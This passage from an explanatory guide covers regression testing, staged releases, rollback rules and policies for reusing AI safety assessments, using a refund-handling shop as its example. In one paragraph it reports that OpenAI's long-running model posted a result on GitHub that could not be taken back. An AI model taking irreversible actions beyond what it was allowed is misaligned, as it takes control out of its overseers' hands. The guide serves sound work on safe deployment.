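Rerunning only the cases that seem related to a change, or those that have failed before, can miss regressions. Most of the regressions in Ma and colleagues' study fell on inputs where the old model's answers had been unanimous, and the length limit in Claude Code had no obvious connection to code quality. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and tests the effect of removing individual lines. The shop's suite costs $2 a run, so the shop has little reason to run only part of it.

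A change in the mix of customers doesn't always require new tests. In the discount forum example, the shop already had a rate for each kind of request, so it could calculate the new overall rate of 91.2% from old results. It would need new test cases only if customers had started doing something it had never measured. The calculation assumes that the new requests citing a promise resemble the old ones, which might not be true if the forum also supplied better wording.

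The expiry date matters because providers don't announce every change. Chauvin and colleagues found suspected changes at a rate equivalent to slightly under 5% per address per month. At that rate, a three-month-old record has very roughly a one-in-seven chance of describing a system that the provider has since changed. The real chance depends heavily on the provider, and some changes don't affect refunds.

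### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the damage from whatever the tests missed. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests for excessive refunds a day and sends 1% of them to a new version. If that version overpays on 1% of them, the shop has a 95% chance of seeing at least one overpayment within 300 requests, or three days. By then the new version will have made about three overpayments, compared with about 300 in a full release.

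A staged rollout works only if the developer measures the right thing and waits long enough. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group first, but measured mainly whether they liked it. Anthropic used small trial groups in 2025, and the serving faults still got through. A 30-minute stage can't reveal a bug that appears only after an hour of idleness. Anthropic has since promised to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude Code less capable, with soak periods that keep the change at one stage for a set time.

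The shop also needs a working copy of the old configuration and a rule, written before the release, for when to return to it. A single overpayment above $500 might be enough to trigger a rollback. OpenAI could edit the system prompt within hours, but the full rollback took about a day, so it helps to have both a quick partial remedy and a complete one. The shop should run the suite after a rollback too, because a rollback is itself a change. Restoring or simplifying old software can expose an unknown fault, as happened when Anthropic removed a patch in August 2025.

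Some effects can't be undone. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its result on GitHub, the company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries that cite it. A refund is also hard to recover once it reaches a customer's bank account, so actions like these need an outside limit from the first stage.

### When developers may reuse old results

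Developers of the most capable models have rules for when an old safety assessment can stand in for a new one. Anthropic's scaling policy of October 2024 required a new comprehensive assessment only when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed (defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a developer skip some requirements, such as evaluation by independent outsiders, if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. The developer must foresee no materially different ways for the new model to cause serious harm. The new model must also score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks and have no known differences, for instance in its safeguards,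 that would increase the risk.

The code's test is better suited to changes in tools or safeguards, because a model can become more dangerous in use without any increase in computing power. But the test depends on what the developer can foresee, and OpenAI called the failures of its long-running model novel. Both sets of rules concern severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than everyday reliability. Neither would require a new assessment if someone added a sentence about word limits to a system prompt, so a company that wants to catch that kind of regression needs a stricter rule of its own.
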